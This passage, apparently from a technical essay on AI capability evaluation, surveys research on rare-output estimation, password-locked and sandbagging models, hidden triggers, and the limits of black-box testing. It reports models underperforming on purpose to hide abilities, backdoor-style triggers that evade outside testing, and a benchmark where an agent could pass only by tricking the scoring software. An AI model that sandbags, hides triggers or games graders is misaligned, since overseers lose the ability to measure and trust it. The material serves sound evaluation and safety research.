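Studies like these are slow and expensive. One alternative is to have a language model play the user, as Bean and colleagues did with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult the same three models, ten times for each combination of scenario and model.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Across combinations, the simulated patients' scores for choosing a course of action only weakly predicted the real participants' scores, and their scores for naming conditions didn't predict the real ones.

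So an evaluator relying on this simulation would have got the wrong average and spread and, for naming conditions, could not have predicted which cases people would find hard. A newer model with better instructions might imitate people more closely, but the only way to find out is to compare it with real users, at least on a sample of the tasks.

### How much training changes the prompts

The prompts a group of users would write can change as its members learn to write better ones. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) tested a 45-minute lesson with 55 engineering students. For each problem, the students saw only pairs of inputs and outputs, and had to work out the rule and write a prompt that would make a language model produce working code. The lesson taught a prompt template that describes the input, the output and the steps between them, then gives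 an example. A control group spent the same time learning to read code.

The students who took the prompting lesson improved by 10.8 percentage points and the control group by 1.1. Each test had eight problems, so even the larger gain was less than one additional problem solved, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Students' confidence in their own prompting grew more than their skill, rising by 35.4 points in the lesson group and 21.9 in the control group.

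In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), users also wrote better prompts and had better conversations after training. Results did not differ significantly between users who had learned different sets of guidelines, of which there were three, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Neither study suggests that a short course would turn the invented beginners into the invented skilled users, although a longer one might.

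### Successes too rare to see in testing

The average over a population can be tiny and still matter when millions of people use a model. Suppose that one query in a million leads to success at some dangerous task. The chance of seeing at least one success in 1,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.1\%$$

so the evaluator will almost certainly see nothing. But ten million uses will produce about ten successes.

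When all 1,000 tests fail, she can still estimate an upper limit on the success rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. At 95 percent confidence, she can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent, or 30,000 successes in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a success. As with GenCtrl's sample bound, this holds only if she draws the tests at random from the prompts that people will use.

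*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of tests. The evaluator deliberately draws prompts from a different distribution *Q*, in which successes are common, and then gives each result a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\rho(G)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim Q}\left[\frac{P_G(u)}{Q(u)}\,s(u)\right]$$

Suppose, for example, that one user in 1,000 asks for step-by-step work, that this gives an 85 percent success rate, and that all other prompts fail. In 1,000 ordinary draws, the evaluator expects a single prompt of the useful kind. If she instead makes half of her test prompts ask for step-by-step work, she gets about 500 of them and 425 successes. Each success has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

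$$\frac{425\times 0.002}{1000}=0.00085$$

which is the right answer, and a much more precise one than she could get from ordinary draws.

The weights also limit how much strange prompts count toward the estimate. An automatic search might add the invented prompt C to the test set, where it would succeed repeatedly, but its weight is zero because nobody in the group would write it. The method fails if *Q* leaves out a kind of working prompt that people do write, because weights can't correct for prompts that the evaluator never tests.

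### Estimating probabilities below one in 100,000

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested importance sampling on very rare outputs. The task was to estimate how often a small language model would rank a particular token first when its input came from a specified random source, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have produced no examples.

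ARC tried two forms of importance sampling. One uses the model's gradients to draw tokens more often at positions where they make the target output more likely. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. Its method of proposing changes comes from greedy coordinate gradient, the search method that found the strings in several earlier experiments. The first form did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact in more complicated ways in larger models.

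ARC also tried a method that needs no successful examples. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that activity would stray far enough to produce the target. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could still give an estimate when nobody can find an input that works, as with the invented password D on the locked copy.

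These experiments differ greatly from real use. The largest model had four layers, the outputs were single tokens, and the random sources generated each token independently of the others, unlike human writers.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to full answers from larger models, holding the request fixed and studying the randomness in the model's replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always picked its top-scoring token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. To estimate such rates, they altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it complied more readily, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

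The method gives the evaluator $s(u)$ for a single prompt, but she still has to find out how often people write that prompt. It also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues say that extending it to conversations would require a simulated user, and the simulated patients in the medical study show how unreliable simulated users can be.

### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

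Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability $s(u)$ that a query produces the behaviour in question. If *n* users each send one query, the chance that at least one of them gets the behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-s(u_i)\big)$$

This can be large even when no single query is reliable.

Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective queries, and a small test will miss the most effective ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how effective those are from the best queries in the test. They convert each query's probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln s)$, which is higher for more effective queries. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score *x* often lies close to a straight line:

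$$\ln \Pr[\psi > x]\approx ax+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that about one query in *n* exceeds is then $-(\ln n+b)/a$. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

This means that the exponent of the probability that the best query works shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the best query in 100 works with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 percent, for the best query in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for the best in 100,000.

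Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their test sizes, which went down to 100 queries, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

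A forecast within a factor of ten is far more useful than knowing only that nothing happened in 900 tests, though the margin is wide. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

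The larger problem is that a language model wrote the queries, and the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Real users change their prompts as they learn, and people who want to misuse a model adapt to its refusals. Extrapolation also can't account for a prompt that is unlike anything in the test. If one user in a million knew the invented password D, nobody could detect that from the ten highest scores among 1,000 outsiders.

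### One set of tests for several groups

A developer may want separate estimates for beginners, skilled users, doctors and programmers. Testing each group's prompts separately requires a new set of tests for every group. But the groups often write many of the same prompts, so the developer can use importance weights to count one test result towards several estimates. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows when this saves effort.

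Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the prompt populations of *m* groups, and let *Q* be the distribution from which the evaluator draws her shared tests. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how badly *Q* covers a group:

$$\chi^2(P_i\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P_i(u)}{Q(u)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the group often writes prompts that are rare in the tests. The *chi-squared radius* *V* is the divergence for the worst-covered group when the evaluator has chosen the best possible *Q*:

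$$V=\min_Q\ \max_i\ \chi^2(P_i\|Q)$$

The theorem says that she can estimate every group's success rate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are that close, using a number of tests proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The proof follows the procedure she would use. To get the estimate for group *i*, she draws prompts from *Q*, records the results, and multiplies each result by the weight $P_i(u)/Q(u)$. Large weights make the estimate noisy. The average squared weight is $1+\chi^2(P_i\|Q)$, which is at most 1 + *V* for the best *Q*. To protect against a few extreme weights, she splits the tests into blocks, averages the weighted results in each block, and takes the median of those averages.

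Suppose she draws half of her prompts from the invented beginners and half from the skilled users, and that both groups word each kind of prompt the same way.

| Kind of prompt | Share of the tests | Weight for beginners | Weight for skilled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 59% | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| A request to work step by step | 25% | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Worked examples | 16% | 0.13 | 1.88 |

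The divergence is 0.36 for both groups, so *V* is at most 0.36. Ignoring the logarithm, the shared set has to be about 1.36 times as large as a set for one group, while two separate sets would together be twice as large.

The savings grow with the number of groups, as long as the groups overlap. If no prompt is more than twice as common in any group as it is in the tests, *V* is at most 1, however many groups there are. The number of tests still rises with the logarithm of the number of groups, and Wu and colleagues prove that in some cases no method can avoid this. If the groups have no prompts in common, a result for one gives no information about the others, and the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of groups.

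They also prove a partial converse. An evaluator who draws her tests independently from a fixed *Q* needs a number of tests at least proportional to $V/\epsilon^2$, provided no group puts vastly more probability than *Q* on prompts that are extremely rare in the tests. Without that condition, the radius can overstate the difficulty. If a group differs from the others only in a few prompts that its members hardly ever write, the divergence can be very large even though those prompts barely affect the group's success rate.

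To calculate the weights, the evaluator has to know each group's prompt population. The theorem lets her run the model fewer times, but she still has to collect logs or recruit people to learn what each group writes. If she is wrong about what beginners write, running more tests won't correct the estimate.

The guarantee also concerns average success, within a fixed margin. The same paper proves that any feasible number of tests may be too few to support a claim that the model never fails on any input. A margin of one percentage point is fine for comparing 28 percent with 67 percent, but useless for a success that happens once in a million queries. Setting ε to one in a million would make $1/\epsilon^2$ a trillion, so for rare successes the evaluator has to choose *Q* to favour the prompts that work, as ARC did, and not just to cover what each group usually writes.

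## Judging a failed search for a working prompt

When every prompt an evaluator tries fails, she has to decide whether another would have worked. A working prompt sets an upper limit on how far the model is from the behaviour, but a failed search proves only that the prompts she tried didn't work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about tests in general, that a completed task shows a system can do at least that much but not how much more it can do. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) observes, a claim that a model can't do something is only as strong as the attempt to elicit it.

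### Updating on a failure

Let π be the evaluator's probability, before the search, that a working prompt exists among the allowed inputs. Let β be the *miss rate*, the chance that the search finds nothing even though a working prompt exists. If she retests every apparent success on new problems, false successes should be rare enough to ignore. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a working prompt exists despite the failure:

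$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, and a working prompt exists for 30 of them. A search that misses 10 percent of such prompts fails on 3 of the 30 and on all of the other 70, so only 3 of the 73 failures, or about 4 percent, are models with a working prompt. If the search misses half of such prompts, the figure is 15 out of 85, or about 18 percent. The figure also depends on the starting probability that a working prompt exists. If 80 of the 100 models had one, the search that misses 10 percent would fail on 28 models, and 8 of those, or about 29 percent, would have a working prompt.

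To estimate the miss rate, she can run the search on tasks for which someone already knows a working prompt, without showing that prompt to the searcher. If the search succeeds on 18 of 20 such tasks, the estimated miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. With a starting probability of 30 percent, the final probability could range from 0.5 to 12 percent.

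Repeating the search may help less than she expects. Suppose that 27 of the 30 models respond to some ordinary wording, which the search misses 10 percent of the time, and that the other 3 respond only to a password, which it always misses. After one failed search, the probability that the model has the capability is 5.7/75.7, or 7.5 percent. More searches would still miss the 3 models with passwords, so the probability can't fall below 3/73, or about 4 percent.

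### Models with a planted capability

Measuring a miss rate requires cases in which the model definitely has the capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. A capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it, so it can be hidden from an auditor but not from the developer.

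Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model by fine-tuning it to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the strong performance without using the password.

The password-locked models had about 7 billion parameters and are now outdated, but researchers still use the design. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes password locking and telling the model in the prompt to do badly as the two established ways to study *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability on a test.

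On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each demonstration contains so little information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than it did but often stayed far below their performance with the password. An evaluator whose demonstrations are worse than the model's best work could therefore set the limit too low.

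Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise right answers. It recovered most of the performance on programming and on finding mistakes in code, but the locked model had to get some answers right by itself first. Results were much worse on competition maths, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

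These experiments don't provide a miss rate for prompt searches. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist prompting, and they warn that the models are a poor test of prompting.

### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid capabilities with ordinary password locking and with a tougher method based on *circuit-breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. They then compared prompting with fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs.

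On multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the hidden capability from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. For those models, a miss rate for prompts measured on multiple-choice questions would therefore have been far too low for programming. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning where possible.

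A year later, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) partly reversed the earlier finding on steering. They measured how much of the gap between a model's scores with and without the password each method closed. On eleven password-locked models that they built, a new form of steering closed 94 to 101 percent of the gap, and fine-tuning closed 90 to 103 percent. On three of the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, the new steering closed 99, 94 and 44 percent. Steering had failed in 2025 largely because of how researchers did it, so a report of a failed search should include the date of the search.

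The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock. Le and colleagues rebuilt one and found that steering left its score slightly below the locked level and fine-tuning closed at most 19 percent of the gap, although the model still did almost as well as the original when given the password. The fine-tuning result is hard to reconcile with Hofstätter and colleagues' success on programming, but the tasks and training may have differed.

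A tuned soft prompt closed at most 2 percent of the gap. The password's embeddings are a soft prompt that works, so if the tuned prompt was long enough to hold them, training failed to find a solution that existed.

The scoring rule also changed the result. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to close 89 percent of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the answer choice, but it closed 35 percent when they also required coherent text.

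### A blind test of the searchers

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test. One team built five models, two of which underperformed unless a trigger was present. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It found one but missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal models. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, and underperformance was hardest to spot when a model had learned to imitate a real weaker model.

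In a second round, the team could also train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore full performance in the models that were hiding their ability. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

The demonstration has to come from a task where the model is underperforming. Taylor and colleagues had no success when they trained on other tasks. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked other subjects, even those behind a different password, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much. An evaluator who has no correct solution to the task may therefore miss a capability that one solution would have brought out.

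### Hidden on purpose or merely hard to prompt for

The miss rates from locked models may not apply to ordinary ones, and the error could go in either direction.

Fine-tuning probably works better on locked models than it would on others. A lock can be a simple rule that checks for a password, and a little training may be enough to undo it. Obstacles that arise naturally may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models on the task itself, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. In an experiment with very small models, they found that undoing a lock built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data as undoing one added later.

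Every test of this kind is also limited because, as Redwood Research points out, an evaluator can only check whether a method recovers a level of performance that someone has already observed. If a model has an ability that nobody has seen it use, testing the method on locked models can't show whether it would find that ability.

For prompt searches, the bias may go the other way. A good password lock leaves very few inputs that work, whereas thousands of wordings may elicit a capability that is merely hard to prompt for. A search that would never find the invented password D might quickly find a prompt like the invented prompt A. The best test cases would be real models that failed at a task until someone found a better prompt, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few.

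How a model came to underperform also affects whether a method can recover its capability. Le and colleagues learned a steering correction from models that had been told to answer wrongly and applied it to models that had been fine-tuned to do so. It closed almost none of the performance gap, although corrections learned from the same kind of model they were applied to closed nearly all of it. A test on one kind of hidden capability is therefore weak evidence about another.

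### What the limit is supposed to cover

Whether a missed prompt matters depends on what the developer wants to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most people could achieve with a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing.

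To justify a limit on what people can achieve, the developer has to show that its testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the likely lone-wolf terrorists and have more skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates elicitation to what different attackers could manage, given their technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources.

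Such a limit can become outdated when someone publishes a better method. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can rerun the tests and respond. If it has released the weights, it can't take them back, and no team of testers can try everything that others might later do to improve the model.

A limit on the model's own behaviour needs a different argument, because even excellent testers may never try the input that matters. If they prompt a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with every request, the developer has to list the ways in which the model might underperform, show that this training would have removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up in many training tasks, so the training would remove it, but sandbagging on a few important tests might not show up at all.

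If the developer fine-tunes the model on the dangerous task instead, it has to establish that a model which underperforms in the test would also underperform in training, that the training penalises this, and that the penalty is enough to stop it. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training never penalises the underperformance.

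Human demonstrations can also teach a model a worse strategy than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training them to work like the experts could therefore have lowered their performance.

A developer who wants a limit on what outsiders can do by typing prompts can ignore the invented password D while it stays secret. D still matters if the developer wants a limit on the model's behaviour, because the password could appear in a deployment input by accident.

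### Why tests alone can't certify a rule

More testing can't replace these arguments. Wu and colleagues prove this for capabilities that amount to following a rule in every case, such as adding any two numbers correctly. Suppose that a task has $2^n$ possible inputs, and that an evaluator wants to estimate how many of them the model gets wrong, to within *M*. She can run *T* tests and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. If

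$$T\,(2M+1)\ \le\ \frac{2^n}{4}$$

then no method can give her an estimate that accurate with a probability of at least two thirds for every possible model.

The proof uses a coin flip to choose between two models. If the coin lands heads, the model makes no errors. If it lands tails, the model gets a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs wrong, at a random position. The two models give the same answers unless a test lands in the block, and the condition keeps the chance of that to about a quarter.

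The evaluator must decide what to report when every test comes back correct. If she reports at most *M* errors, she will be wrong whenever the model is faulty and her tests missed the block, which has a probability of about ½ × ¾ = ⅜. If she reports more than *M* errors, she will be wrong whenever the model is perfect, which happens half the time. Under either policy, she is wrong more than a third of the time.

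For example, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. If a model has to add any such pair, even 137 million tests aren't enough to estimate the number of errors reliably to within 1,000. A thousand errors would matter only if the claim is that the model never fails. They would hardly affect its average accuracy, which the evaluator could estimate from a modest random sample.

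Assuming that the model is simple doesn't help, because a rule such as "give a wrong answer for inputs between these two" takes only two comparisons. Wu and colleagues proved the theorem for small logic circuits and expect similar results for neural networks.

An assumption about how errors are spread across inputs can help. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random tests will detect a wrong function in all but about one in a million cases.

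### A single hidden trigger

The same argument applies to a failed search, with success and failure swapped. Suppose a model fails under every possible prompt, except perhaps one. With *M* = 0, the block shrinks to a single input and the condition becomes $T\le 2^n/4$. An evaluator could therefore try a quarter of all possible prompts and still be unable to tell reliably whether any prompt works. For the invented password D, a quarter is about 77 million guesses. If the evaluator started with a 30 percent probability that some password works, 77 million failures would lower it only to 24 percent.

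Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. For example, snow could be a trigger for a self-driving car whose test data contain little of it. If each test has probability ε of hitting the trigger, the probability that at least one of *m* tests hits it is at most *m*ε. For a randomly placed trigger, this bound holds even if the evaluator chooses each test after seeing the earlier results, because tests that miss the trigger give no hint of where it is. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone who knows a secret could activate a trigger at will, even though no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal the trigger.

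A failed search is stronger evidence if any prompt that works has many similar prompts that also work. This is plausible for ordinary requests like the invented prompt A, but not for a model that someone may have tampered with. An evaluator with access to the weights can also try fine-tuning, although this can fail too, as it did with the circuit-broken models.

### Failures caused by the test

An evaluator should check that the test could have recorded a success before treating a failure as evidence about the model. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks that no AI agent had honestly solved and found that only 78 were valid evidence that the agents had fallen short.

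| What the check found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| An agent could pass only by tricking the scoring software | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task could be solved | 21 |
| The author's solution passed and no other fault appeared | 78 |

In one task, all 18 attempts broke down for technical reasons before the agent did any real work, but the task was still scored 0 percent, the same as a sound task that every agent failed. Even among the 78 tasks, the author's solution had passed more than once for only 25. An evaluator searching for a prompt can do a similar check by running a known correct answer through the scoring software to confirm that it passes, then an empty answer to confirm that it fails.

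### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should report details such as the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. They should also state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. The summary checklist doesn't include a miss rate, which readers need to decide how much weight to give a failed search.

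A report of a failed search should therefore state:

- the choices that the evaluator made before the search: the success rule, the starting text, the sampling procedure, the allowed inputs, and who was searching with what access
- the exact model version and any safeguards that were active
- the evidence that a correct answer would have passed the success rule
- when the search took place, which methods and example solutions it used, and how many queries and hours it took
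- the best score that any prompt reached on new problems, with its margin of error
- how often the same search succeeded when a working prompt was known to exist, and how those cases differ from this one
- whether the limit applies to particular users or to the model's behaviour in deployment, and what result would overturn it

For the invented maths task, such a report might read: "In March, two engineers without access to the weights spent 40 hours and 5,000 queries testing readable prompts of up to 100 tokens. The best prompt solved 45 percent of 200 new problems. The same procedure had found a working prompt in 18 of 20 test cases, none of which involved a password." A reader who had thought there was a 30 percent chance that a readable prompt of this length would work could lower that to about 4 percent. The reader would also know that nobody had tested the procedure on a password like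 the invented D.

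## Whether one graded measure can support an ability claim

An evaluator whose search succeeds instead has to decide what the model can do, based on one or more working prompts and several measures of how reachable each one is. A single score would make this easy, since a high score could support the claim that the model can do the task, and a low score could support the claim that it can't. The figures for the five invented prompts show why such a score is hard to get.

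| Measure | A (work step by step) | B (worked examples) | C (meaningless string) | D (password) | E (contains the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 600 | 10 | 6 at most | 1 or more |
| Surprisal | 24 bits | 1,551 bits | 143 bits | About 28 bits | 10 bits or more |
| Perplexity | 8 | 6 | 20,000 | 26 or more | Varies |
| Finding it | A few tries | A teacher's afternoon | A long automatic search | About 154 million guesses | Solving the problem |
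| Using a copy | Typing a phrase | Pasting 600 tokens | Pasting 10 tokens | Typing six letters | Helps with one problem only |
| Beginners who write this kind of prompt | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | Left out |
| Skilled users who write it | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% | Left out |

The table has no row for soft prompts or small weight changes because they show how close a model is to a skill, not how easily someone could find a particular text. The column for D describes the locked copy of the model, on which A and B don't work, so comparing D with the others partly means comparing two models.

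A does better than C in every row, better than B in every row except perplexity, and better than D except where only brevity counts. The order of B, C and D depends on the measure. From shortest to longest, they are D, C, B. From easiest to hardest for an outsider to find, they are B, C, D. The developer who chose the password already has it, so for her D comes first on both measures.

Prompt E scores better than prompt A on length and surprisal, but it is the only prompt that shows no mathematical ability. An evaluator therefore has to exclude it using some other criterion before ranking the prompts.

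### Putting a price on a bit

One cautious rule is to rank one prompt above another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This gives a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs unranked. Of the six pairs among A, B, C and D, the rule ranks only one, A above C. If the evaluator drops perplexity because it ignores length, the rule also ranks A above B, but the other four pairs remain unranked.

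To rank every pair, she needs weights. Suppose she converts each prompt's surprisal to dollars at some price per bit and adds the cost of finding the prompt. Assume that finding A costs $1, B $200, C $500 and D $154,000, the figure calculated earlier for guessing at a tenth of a cent per query.

| Price of one bit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $3 | $355 | $514 | $154,003 |
| $2,000 | $48,001 | $3,102,200 | $286,500 | $210,000 |

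A has the lowest score at any dollar price per bit, because it does best on both measures. The order of the other three changes from B, C, D to D, C, B as the price rises, and nothing about the model or the prompts determines what that price should be. The sum also counts some difficulties twice. For example, D takes so many guesses because its six letters hold 28 bits.

A specific purpose can remove the need for a price. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many members of a group *G* would find a prompt with a success rate of at least *r* before they used up a budget *b*:

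$$R(G,b,r)=\Pr_{g\sim G}\big[\,g \text{ finds a prompt } u \text{ with } s(u)\ge r \text{ within budget } b\,\big]$$

Length, surprisal and search effort now matter only insofar as they affect which prompts people find. With a budget of one message and a required success rate of 80 percent, the score is 12 percent for the invented beginners and 70 percent for the skilled users. On the locked copy, an outsider with 1,000 guesses has about a 1 in 309,000 chance of success, while the developer's chance is 100 percent. The evaluator still has to make users choose the prompt before they see the problems, to exclude prompts like E.

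This score depends on all three choices, and changing any one of them can change how models rank. Suppose that 30 percent of users find a working prompt for one model with a single message and 40 percent within ten. For a second model, the figures are 10 and 80 percent. The first model's skill is easier to reach with one message, but the second's is easier to reach with ten. An evaluator who doesn't know the message budget can rank two models only if one scores higher at every plausible budget.

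### Whether the model tried

A score like this concerns people using a model. Harding and Sharadin analyze the abilities of the model itself. They keep "some set of background conditions" from the orthodox analysis and add an idea from older accounts of human ability, that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their *conditional analysis of model abilities*, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the queries for X: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

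They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" part and don't assume that a model has a will or intentions. A good explanation should predict what would happen if circumstances were different, so they propose testing whether the output changes when the evaluator makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 34, and stays the same when she makes one that doesn't, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that meets both conditions counts as trying even if its output is wrong.

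The two rigged requests for 57 each fail one of the conditions. Prompt E also fails, but only if the evaluator changes the numbers in the question and leaves the rest of the input alone. If she instead reruns the procedure that produces E, it will calculate the new answer and insert it into the prompt, and the output will change just as it would if the model were adding.

Taken literally, the test is too easy to pass. A model that multiplies the two numbers also gives a new output when 23 becomes 24 and the same output when the question is reworded, so it would count as trying to add. Harding and Sharadin say elsewhere that an output counts as an attempt at addition only if addition explains it better than rival explanations such as multiplication. In practice, the evaluator has to list the likely rivals and find inputs for which they predict different outputs. For long answers, she should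 compare the final results, since the wording of a solution can change from run to run.

Their evaluation procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, including different prompts.
3. Run all the queries under each set.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that are left.

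In symbols, with *r* again for the success rate that counts as reliable, the procedure checks whether

$$\text{for some } B:\quad \Pr_q\big[\,M \text{ succeeds on } q\ \big|\ M \text{ tries},\,B\,\big]\ \ge\ r$$

Suppose that with prompt A the imagined model makes a real attempt at 190 of the 200 maths problems and solves 170 of them. Its success rate is 85 percent over all problems and 89 percent over its attempts. With another prompt, it might attempt only five problems and solve all five. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and caution is needed here because those five problems may have been the easiest.

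Separating attempts from successes helps explain what different prompts do. Worked examples like those in B can get a model to try the task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries. The model would still succeed if it tried, which is why an unusual prompt can bring the behaviour back.

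The test doesn't fit some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. It also can't distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at what happens inside the model.

### Where reachability enters the conditional analysis

The definition doesn't limit how hard the right conditions can be to find. If the model's answers track the numbers in the problems, the strange string C supports the claim "the model can do this" just as well as A does. The password D supports the same claim about the locked copy.

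Changing one letter of the password looks irrelevant because the maths problem stays the same, yet the locked copy's performance collapses. On a strict reading of the test, the copy therefore counts as not trying even when it gets everything right. The tester should treat the password as part of the background conditions and hold it fixed while rewording the problem. Otherwise the test would partly measure reachability, because the result would depend on how many neighbouring prompts work.

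Harding and Sharadin discuss difficulty in a few places outside the definition. They suggest that the computation needed to fine-tune a model for a task could be a natural proxy for how hard the capability is to elicit. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A customer service bot, for example, may only let users choose questions from a fixed menu. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks it in that deployment. For claims about a deployment, the evaluator has to limit the inputs to those the deployment allows, but she still asks only whether any of them works.

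They also mention a possible extra condition, that an action has to be "practically available" to the model, and suggest measuring this by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. This measure is graded, but it applies only once the input is fixed. A correct solution can therefore be highly available in this sense even if the prompt has to contain a password that nobody knows.

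### What a user can do with the model

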